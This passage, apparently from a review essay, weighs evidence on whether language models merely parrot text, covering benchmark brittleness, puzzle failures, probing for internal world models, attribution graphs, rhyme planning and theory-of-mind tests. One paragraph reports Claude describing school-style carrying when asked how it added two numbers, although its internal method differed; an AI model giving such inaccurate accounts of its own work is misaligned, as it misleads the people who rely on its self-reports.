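A second result is harder to attribute to chance. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the new versions. If the original questions were no different from the new versions, at least 21 of 25 independent models would do this only about once in 2,200 times. The models are not independent, because they all answered the same 100 original questions, but Mirzadeh and colleagues reasonably suspect that some of those questions had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, so some models were already not very sensitive to such changes in 2024.

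The researchers also made questions longer. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 after that, so an hour costs $31. Adding a further price cut after 25 minutes brings the total to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings it to $18. Every model tested did worse as the researchers added such clauses. They interpret the decline as a sign of pattern matching, but anyone solving a longer problem has more chances to make a mistake.

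The largest drops in accuracy came from adding an irrelevant detail. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy on such questions fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview did significantly worse. Adding eight solved versions of the same question to the prompt, all without the extra detail, generally didn't help, though a few of the weaker models did much better.

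Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute these mistakes to patterns in the training text, where a remark like the one about small kiwis usually calls for a subtraction. That is plausible, but the same habit can come from understanding how people communicate. As Grice observed, readers normally assume that a writer mentions a detail for a reason, and in school exercises the reason is nearly always that the answer depends on it. In a French experiment from around 1980, researchers told primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked for the captain's age. Most pupils added the numbers.

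A fair retest on current models would need new questions, since the templates from *GSM-Symbolic* have been public since 2024 and may be in the training data of later models. There seems to be no comparable retest of how irrelevant details affect models from 2025 and 2026.

### The Tower of Hanoi and the river crossing

In 2025 several of the same researchers at Apple tested reasoning models like o1 on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, *The Illusion of Thinking*). One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

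Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini all did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 did better on moderately hard puzzles than versions that didn't reason at length, but those versions were as good or better on the easiest ones. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to reason more briefly, although they were well below their length limit. In the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle with jumping checkers, they failed at about the same point even when the prompt included a complete solution procedure.

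In a June 2025 comment that lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author, Alex Lawsen objected that the largest solutions were too long for the models to write out. He also reported that models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks when allowed to answer with a program that prints the moves.

The objection about length is right for the largest puzzles but doesn't explain why Claude began to fail at eight disks. If each move takes about ten tokens, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Even a model that wrote out the solution twice, once in its reasoning and once in its answer, would not run out of space before 12 disks. The programs are also weak evidence that the models understood the puzzle, because the solution is a standard programming exercise and must appear in the training text many times.

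Small errors explain more. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the length of the solution as one of the properties that limit how well a model can learn such a puzzle, since errors compound with each move. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and one wrong move spoils the answer. Its chance of success would be

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
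|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The result would look like a collapse, although the model used the same method throughout and was almost as reliable as a careful person. This would also explain why supplying the procedure didn't help, since a model that already knows the procedure but makes mistakes in carrying it out gains nothing from reading it again.

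A constant error rate doesn't fully explain these failures. With 12 disks, Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves, but with 10 disks it made more than 100 correct moves first. If it were 99.9% reliable on each move, it would nearly always get through the first 50 without a mistake, regardless of the number of disks.

The fourth puzzle, the river crossing, caused the other dispute. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the versions given to the models have no solution, so no answer could have been correct. The paper also repeats both experiments. Models succeeded on solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could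 work through it in stages.

The unsolvable versions don't account for all the failures in the original experiment. The river crossing with three pairs and a boat for two can be solved in 11 crossings, but Claude made a mistake by about the fifth, even though it could solve a Tower of Hanoi with 31 moves almost perfectly. Shojaee and colleagues think this is probably because larger river crossings are rare on the web, which would be a frequency effect. Yet the version with three pairs is an old puzzle, usually told about jealous husbands and their wives. If that version was in Claude's training data, Claude may have failed to recognise it with actors and agents, which would fit the parrot account well. The two puzzles also call for different skills, since a simple recipe gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while the river crossing requires searching for moves that break no rule.

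### From brittleness to parroting

The parrot account predicts that models will be brittle, but brittleness supports the account only to the extent that other explanations don't predict it too. People are also brittle. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared people with language models on several kinds of logic problem, and both did better when the content fitted common beliefs.

In one kind of problem, the task is to judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. "All birds can fly, and penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is a valid argument with a false premise, and people tend to judge such arguments invalid because they reject the conclusion. Another is the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people choose wrongly, but they do much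 better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, although the logic is the same.

Wu and colleagues found the same kind of effect in their logic problems. Models were right more often when the premises were true, and when the correct answer matched the real-world truth of the conclusion. People show this effect too, which suggests that both people and models use what they know about the world as well as the form of an argument, and that the two can conflict. The effect is weaker evidence that models can't reason, because the same argument would apply to people.

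Neither Wu and colleagues nor Mirzadeh and colleagues tested people, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's decline is peculiar to models. Wu and colleagues expect that people short of time would also do worse under altered rules, but that people who could reason at leisure and correct themselves would get most answers right. That is plausible for base nine. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a child who understood the mathematics would not be confused by new names.

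Parroting is easiest to distinguish from unreliable reasoning when a model passes an easy check but then performs at chance, as GPT-4 did with the rearranged chessboard, or when it can recall a fact in one direction but not at all in the other. Both results come from models of 2023 or earlier. A drop from 98% to 39%, followed by a recovery to 88% with a few examples, fits a learned procedure better than a store of familiar sequences. Even a severe failure does not show what a model has represented. For instance, a network trained on taxi routes can give good directions and then fail when the route needs a detour, and only examining its internal states can show whether it had a poor map or none at all.

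## Models of the world found inside language models

Since 2022 researchers have looked inside networks to test the claim that language models have no model of the world. Their results bear on three conclusions: that a network's activations contain information about a situation, that the network uses this information to produce its output, and that the information is about the world and not just a summary of the text. Evidence for one need not support the others.

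### A network trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but the colour of a disc depends on every capture since a player placed it.

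Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "E3", with one token for each square. The network had no information about the rules or the board, not even that B4 is next to C4. In games it had not seen, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, still made an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

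The researchers then trained a probe to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. On an untrained network, the probe was wrong only about 26% of the time, because even an untrained network passes on some information about the moves. On Othello-GPT, it was wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, so the activations also contained the colours of the discs.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Without the edit, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors when compared with the same legal moves. The edits worked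 just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

Those impossible boards are a problem for the recombination claim, because no training game continues from such a position. If a board counts as a world, Othello-GPT is also a counterexample to the 2021 definition, which denies "any model of the world". In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples. The result therefore doesn't depend on one network's design, though all the models were trained on Othello.

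### How the network works out the board

Li and colleagues got these results with a fairly powerful probe. Simpler probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. This left open the possibility that the probe, not the network, was working out part of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the simple probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. Othello-GPT encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and these labels swap every turn. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. No weighted sum can calculate an either-or condition of this kind. When Nanda and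 colleagues trained simple probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%, and probes this simple have little capacity to compute the board themselves. The researchers could also change a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which left 0.10 errors per position.

The network has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it has to work out the position afresh from the whole list of moves, rather than update a board after each one as a person would. Researchers who traced its calculations in 2024 found many local rules. For example, when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", since the player who has just moved may have captured them. Other rules correct this one when it is wrong, and it doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Nanda and colleagues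 also found that late in the game the network often works out the legal moves before it has the board right. Most empty squares are legal at that stage of the game, so simpler rules may be enough.

The network has learned many partial regularities and no general rule for captures, which is closer to the parrot account than the phrase "world model" suggests. But together these regularities produce a nearly perfect representation of the board, and the network's moves depend on it. A large collection of local rules can model a situation, though it may be less reliable than a general rule in rare positions.

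### Places, dates and changing situations

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether the activations of Llama 2, a model trained on ordinary text, encode where places are. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through the model and trained simple probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. In the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, the probes accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places they had not been trained on. The figure was 89% for the release dates of songs, films and books, but only 36% for locations within New York City.

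These results might overstate what the model has learned. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, a probe could learn from its own training data where each country lies. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with whole countries left out. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing would give an error of 50%. The error rose from 7% to 16% for the missing countries. The probes tended to put a missing country in roughly the right direction from the others but at the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own map, in different coordinates. Leaving out data had less effect on the probes for dates, where omitting a whole century of historical figures raised the error only from 11.5% to 11.9%.

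A map in the activations is consistent with the idea that models learn from which words appear together. People often mention neighbouring cities together, and earlier researchers had used such co-occurrences to recover rough coordinates for a few hundred cities. The parrot account is wrong only if it assumes that patterns of word co-occurrence can't also contain information about where things are.

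There is less evidence that Llama 2 uses the map. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons whose activity follows location or date. When they held one of the date neurons at different values, the smallest model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. They conjecture that the model builds a more general causal model of the world on these representations, but say they have not shown this. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used their data to trace dates and places in Llama 2 as continuous curves and surfaces, which adds detail about what the model represents but not about how it uses those representations.

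Unlike a map of the Earth, the situation in a story often changes, so a model must keep track of it. In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas tested two language models on passages about moving objects and pouring liquids between beakers. Probes could recover much of the final situation, though with many errors. When the researchers replaced the activations for one beaker with those from a passage in which it had been emptied, the model's continuation generally treated it as empty. If the no-world-model claim were true, this kind of edit should fail. The models were small, and the researchers had trained them further on such passages.

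### Programs with examples of what they do

Bender and Koller's Java thought experiment concerned a model that sees the text of programs but never their inputs or outputs. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied a similar but easier case. They trained a transformer on programs for moving around a small grid. The training text preceded each program with several examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but never showed the grid between instructions.

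A probe could nevertheless recover these intermediate grids from the activations, and it became more accurate as the network's training went on. Since the activations also contain the instructions, the probe might have learned to run the programs itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions meant, for example by swapping two of the robot's turns, and trained new probes to predict the grids that would follow under the changed meanings. A probe that ran the programs should have learned either version equally well, but the new probes did worse. This suggests that the network had already computed part of the result using the original meanings.

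The experiment doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim about Java, because the network's training data contained the kind of examples they had excluded. It does count against their remark that developers would first have to equip a learner to interpret unit tests, since Jin and Rinard's network had no such help and learned only to predict the next token. However, the network had an easier task than a model trained on GitHub, because every program came with examples in the same format. The experiment also doesn't show that the network used the intermediate grids when it wrote programs, because Jin and Rinard altered the meanings for the probe but not the network's activations.

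### Addition by rotation

Researchers have also found procedures inside networks. One is for modular addition, which people use with clocks. For example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and four colleagues studied a one-layer transformer they had trained to do this with a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The transformer first memorised those sums and got most others wrong. Much later in training, it began to get the others right.

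The network had learned to represent each number as an angle. For a number a and a rotation speed ω, it calculated cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), then combined these values for the two numbers in the sum using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

Its score for each possible answer c was roughly the sum, over a few speeds, of

cos(ω(a + b − c))

This term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. At a speed of one full turn per 113 hours, an answer off by one would score 0.998, almost a tie. At 35 times that speed, it would score −0.37. The network used five speeds, and only the right answer scored highly at all of them. The network failed when the researchers removed these five rotations from the calculation, but it did slightly better when they removed all the other rotations.

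The network therefore went from storing sums to calculating them without any change in its training objective. But it was tiny and did nothing else, and its training penalised large parameters, which favours compact solutions. Larger models may use less compact methods. A 2024 study by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each work for some of the sums.

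### Tracing an answer through Claude

In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the last digit identifies it as 95. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum, such as when the model predicted the year of a journal volume from its number.

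When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. The parrot account fits this explanation well, because Claude repeated what people write about addition and didn't describe what it had done. The account fits the addition less well, since the model had developed its own method, which its training text is unlikely to have described.

The researchers used attribution graphs to find these mechanisms. They first trained a substitute for parts of the model, made of features that people can often interpret. They then calculated, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. They removed the weak connections, grouped related features and labelled the groups by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by suppressing or activating the same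 features in that model.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Dallas that activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which may reflect how often the two names occur together. To test the route through Texas, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". A direct association between "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain these answers, because the prompt still mentioned only Dallas. The model relied on an intermediate fact, that Dallas is in Texas, which appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

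Attribution graphs have serious limits. The Anthropic researchers said the graphs gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly, so part of each calculation appears only as unexplained error. The graphs also take as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, so they can't explain cases in which that choice largely determines the result. And each graph covers one prompt, so the Dallas result doesn't show how often Claude reasons in two steps when it could use a direct association. The researchers used the same methods to find the familiar-name mechanism that can cause hallucinations, and evidence that the model plans rhymes ahead.

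### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, described a wider search for such intermediate concepts using a new tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages an activation's effect on later output over many contexts to find the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize" (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

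According to a summary of *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, representations in the J-space are weaker than others in the model but affect its performance on tasks that require flexible reasoning. Once "France" is active in the J-space, for example, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. One would expect a model of a situation, but not a link between two words, to have a single internal state that supports several different answers.

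The same summary reports that Claude doesn't need the J-space for most of what it writes. When the researchers kept Claude from using it, Claude still conversed fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it lost what they call higher-order cognitive functions. This gives some support to the weaker version of the no-world-model claim, that most of a model's text doesn't depend on a model of the world. The support is limited because the lens detects only concepts close to being put into words. A model could track a key's location in some other form, as Othello-GPT does with its discs.

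The name comes from a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for report and deliberate reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), while the research was still under way. They write that the Anthropic report changed partly in response to their questions, so theirs is an informed outside opinion but not a replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and adds that the findings neither establish nor rule out that Claude has experiences.

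### Near-perfect turns and an impossible map

A network's legal moves can be weak evidence that it keeps track of the situation. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time without keeping track of the board, because columns are rarely full.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this example to argue for tests that look further ahead than one move. If two taxi routes arrive at the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the same directions should be possible from then on. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street in their data. One network learned from the shortest routes between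 two points, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random wanderings. The results were:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersection identified by a probe | Same continuations after routes that meet (1 is perfect) | Valid routes after detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Shortest with altered lengths | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0% |
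| Random | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 51% |

The researchers created detours by replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. The network trained on shortest routes found a valid route 99% of the time without detours, but 66% of the time when they forced such a turn at 1% of steps.

The researchers also tried to reconstruct the map implied by 6,400 routes from the network trained on random wanderings. To fit those routes, the map needed streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional errors didn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the streets of Manhattan.

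Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of that network and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, they changed the position encoded in the activations to a different intersection one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network chose the right move from the new position in more than half of the trials. The activations also encoded the streets, since a probe could predict where 89% of legal moves led. A separate mechanism acted like a compass, favouring turns towards the destination. When the researchers removed it, the network still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

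According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can replace it. This happens mostly when a long ride is still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the test of matching continuations. The network represented the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs on which it failed the test.

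Strengthening the position signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, which supports this explanation. But success with detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so more than a quarter of those rides still failed. Beckmann and colleagues also confirm part of the earlier conclusion, since they could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections in the networks trained on the two kinds of shortest route. These figures are compatible with the 91% and 92% in the table, because the later study used a different method and counted intersections instead of moments in a ride. A network that gives good directions may therefore have a good map or lack one, depending partly on the routes in its training data.

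Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in general language models, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test has the same weakness as the reconstructed map because it examined only their answers. Still, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) argue in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* that transformers in general rely mainly on surface co-occurrence and fail to represent entities consistently, and they propose a different architecture. Beckmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others, which found that models can form a representation from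 their prompt and then fail to use it.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained Kepler's results and applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns such a law. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, described only by the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in later positions.

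They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned something like this law, a little extra training should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the formulas didn't include distance at all. A comparison model that had the true masses and distances led to Newton's law each time.

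One objection is that the task didn't require Newton's law. The simulated planets didn't affect one another, so each followed a fixed ellipse that Kepler's rules were enough to predict. A small planet's own mass also has almost no effect on its path, so the network could hardly have learned the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the network two true force values from each system they tested, and by repeating a version of the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The results were just as bad. But the five formulas are weaker evidence than they look. If the predictions are poor, a search for a formula may simply fit the noise, in which case the network hasn't learned any of the five laws.

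The experiment measures what a network learns easily from a little new data, not what its activations contain. Vafa and colleagues retrained Othello networks to output the board, and the networks often got it wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They take this to mean that the networks recover only as much of the board as they need for the next move. Beckmann and colleagues found a related pattern in the taxi network, which represents intersections similarly when they have the same legal turns. They think this is useful because the network's next turn will still be legal if it confuses two such intersections.

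These results are strong evidence against the idea that accurate prediction leads a network to the simplest explanation of its data. But they don't support the claim that a network has no model of a situation, since it could track the planets' motion closely without representing the force between them.

### Whether the models are about the world

Bender and Koller can answer the Othello experiments without disputing the results. Anyone with the rules and the list of moves can calculate an Othello board without seeing one. Othello-GPT's board could therefore be a compact description of the patterns in its text, which they never denied a network could learn. If people played a card game with the same structure and recorded it with the same 60 symbols, the same network would represent the cards just as well. Nothing inside it determines that its symbols stand for squares and discs. The same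 argument applies to Jin and Rinard's grids, which also reached their network as tokens.

Llama 2's map is harder to dismiss as a description of text, because people wrote that text partly in response to where places are. They would have written different things about Lisbon if it were in Norway. But Gurnee and Tegmark's probes supplied the latitudes and longitudes, and the results for countries left out of the probes' training suggest that the model's own coordinates are different. The model may be like Michael's octopus, with most of the structure in place and only a few links to the world missing. Or it may already have those links, if its words inherit their reference from the people who wrote the text. Philosophers disagreed about whether this was true of the octopus.

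Beckmann and colleagues argue that the taxi network meets two conditions from the philosophical literature for representing a world: its internal structure matches the streets, and it uses that match to choose turns. A critic could object that the network would work equally well for an imaginary city with the same layout. On Mollo and Millière's account, the network's internal states are about Manhattan if training preserved them because they tracked Manhattan's streets. Someone who thinks that reference requires perception or action would disagree, and more accurate probes would not resolve that disagreement.

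The July 2026 findings raise the same problem in another form. Because the Jacobian lens selects representations by their effect on words, finding "France" with it doesn't show whether the model represents the country or is preparing to output its name. One representation leads to the capital, the currency and the continent, which is evidence that it does more than prepare a single word, but not that the model has contact with France.

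The denial of "any model of the world" can therefore mean two things. One is that no representation of a situation affects what a model writes, which the experiments with edited activations refute for several networks, including Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Dallas example. The other is that such representations have no connection with anything outside text. The experiments do not refute this second claim, but it adds little to the 2020 argument about meaning. It also gives no reason to expect a model to lose track of a key or give bad directions, since a map can guide a route correctly whether or not it meets philosophical conditions for being about the streets.

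## Communicative intent in chatbots and agents

A network can model a city's streets accurately without intending to communicate anything. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argues that language models have no communicative intent and that readers supply the coherence they find in the text. Today's chatbots are a harder test of these claims than GPT-3 was, because developers have trained them to respond to people and connected many of them to tools that let them act.

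### Conversation as something two people do

In her February 2026 lecture, Bender drew on the psychologist Herbert Clark's view that conversation is a joint activity. Two people playing a duet adjust to each other, and neither could play it alone. Similarly, a speaker shapes a remark for a particular hearer, watches for signs that the hearer understands, and rephrases it if they don't.

Bender argues that writing still connects author and reader, though less directly than conversation does, since most authors never meet their readers. Readers can't ask what the author meant, but they use the skills they learned in conversation and still imagine a mind behind the text. Bender told El País that people who know a language well stop noticing its form and seem to experience the meaning directly. On this account, a chatbot's user does all the work of communication that two people would normally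 share.

Bender's case also concerns responsibility. Someone who says it is raining publicly commits to that claim, and others can hold her to it. Nobody can do the same with a program, and in El Español Bender said that laws should regulate companies, not the actions of machines. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. Still, whether a speaker can be held accountable is a poor test of whether it has intent.

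In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend "conversation simulator" instead of "chatbot", "output" instead of "answer" and "success condition" instead of "goal". They call an AI agent a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". Such terms discourage readers from assuming there is a speaker but, like "parrot", they presuppose that there is none.

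Corrections are the hardest case for the joint-activity argument. If a traveller types that she meant the other station, a chatbot will usually revise its directions, which at least looks like the joint activity Clark describes. Whether it really is joint activity depends partly on whether the model keeps track of what she wants.

### ELIZA and the reader's share

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described a program called ELIZA that searched a user's sentence for keywords and rearranged the words by fixed rules. When a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA swapped the pronouns and printed "Your boyfriend made you come here". If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can plausibly seem to know almost nothing about the world. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched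 him work on the program for months, yet she asked him to leave the room while she used it. The tendency to credit such programs with understanding is now called the ELIZA effect.

Psychologists have since measured how readily people do this. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 American adults to rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. Only a third chose the lowest rating, which meant that it clearly had none, though the other two thirds included people who were merely unsure. Frequent users tended to give higher ratings.

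In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program, then say which was the person. They picked ELIZA as the person 23% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time with instructions to adopt a particular persona, but 36% of the time without them. The network was the same in both cases, so its style accounted for much of the difference.

These results support the psychological part of the reader-illusion claim, but they reveal little about what is in the model. Suppose readers sense a mind behind 90% of the texts that have one and 90% of the texts that don't. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text has a mind behind it, once a reader has sensed one, are

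(0.9 / 0.9) × the odds beforehand

so the reader's impression changes nothing. A reflex that responds equally to everything is no evidence of a mind, and for the same reason it is no evidence against one. ELIZA clearly had no picture of its user, because anyone can read its rules and see that they contain none. A language model has no such list of rules, so researchers have to look for aims and pictures of other people in its activations and its behaviour.

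### Choosing the rhyme first

In 2025 Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line began, which suggests that the model planned the rhyme instead of improvising it at the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had shaped the words leading up to it as well as the ending. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the line ended with "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme itself.

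The researchers also added planned words of their own. In 25 poems, they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. After a line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". When they tried the edit at different positions in one poem, it worked only at the line break. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their tools missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan.

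In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) objected that this evidence rested on a few examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with the other. They then added a multiple of that difference at a single token near the end of a first line. After a line ending in "wing", Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without the edit. With the edit for "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

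Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of a line led up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Every model restored the rhyme more often than chance. They found something similar in answers to questions, where an edit that favoured "heart" over "eye" also made models write "a" more often than "an" before they reached the noun.

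The models select a target word and write towards it, which is hard to reconcile with "haphazardly" in the 2021 definition and is part of what people mean by intending something. However, a rhyme is a property of form, and the plan covers one line. A poet may pick "rabbit" for the rhyme and also want to make a child laugh. The experiments found that the models aim for a rhyme, but did not test whether they also aim to affect a reader.

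### Stories about what other people believe

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want "theory of mind". A standard test is to predict what someone with a false belief will think or do. In one story, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag full of popcorn but can't see inside. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Someone who can track beliefs should say that Sam expects chocolate and that John will look for the cat in the basket.

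In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed such tests about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the stories so that the correct answer changed too. GPT-3.5 kept giving the old answer:

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the old answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
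| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the basket, then on the box, and John looks around | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

When asked what Sam would be delighted to eat from the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, but adding just one extra space before a sentence switched its answer to chocolate.

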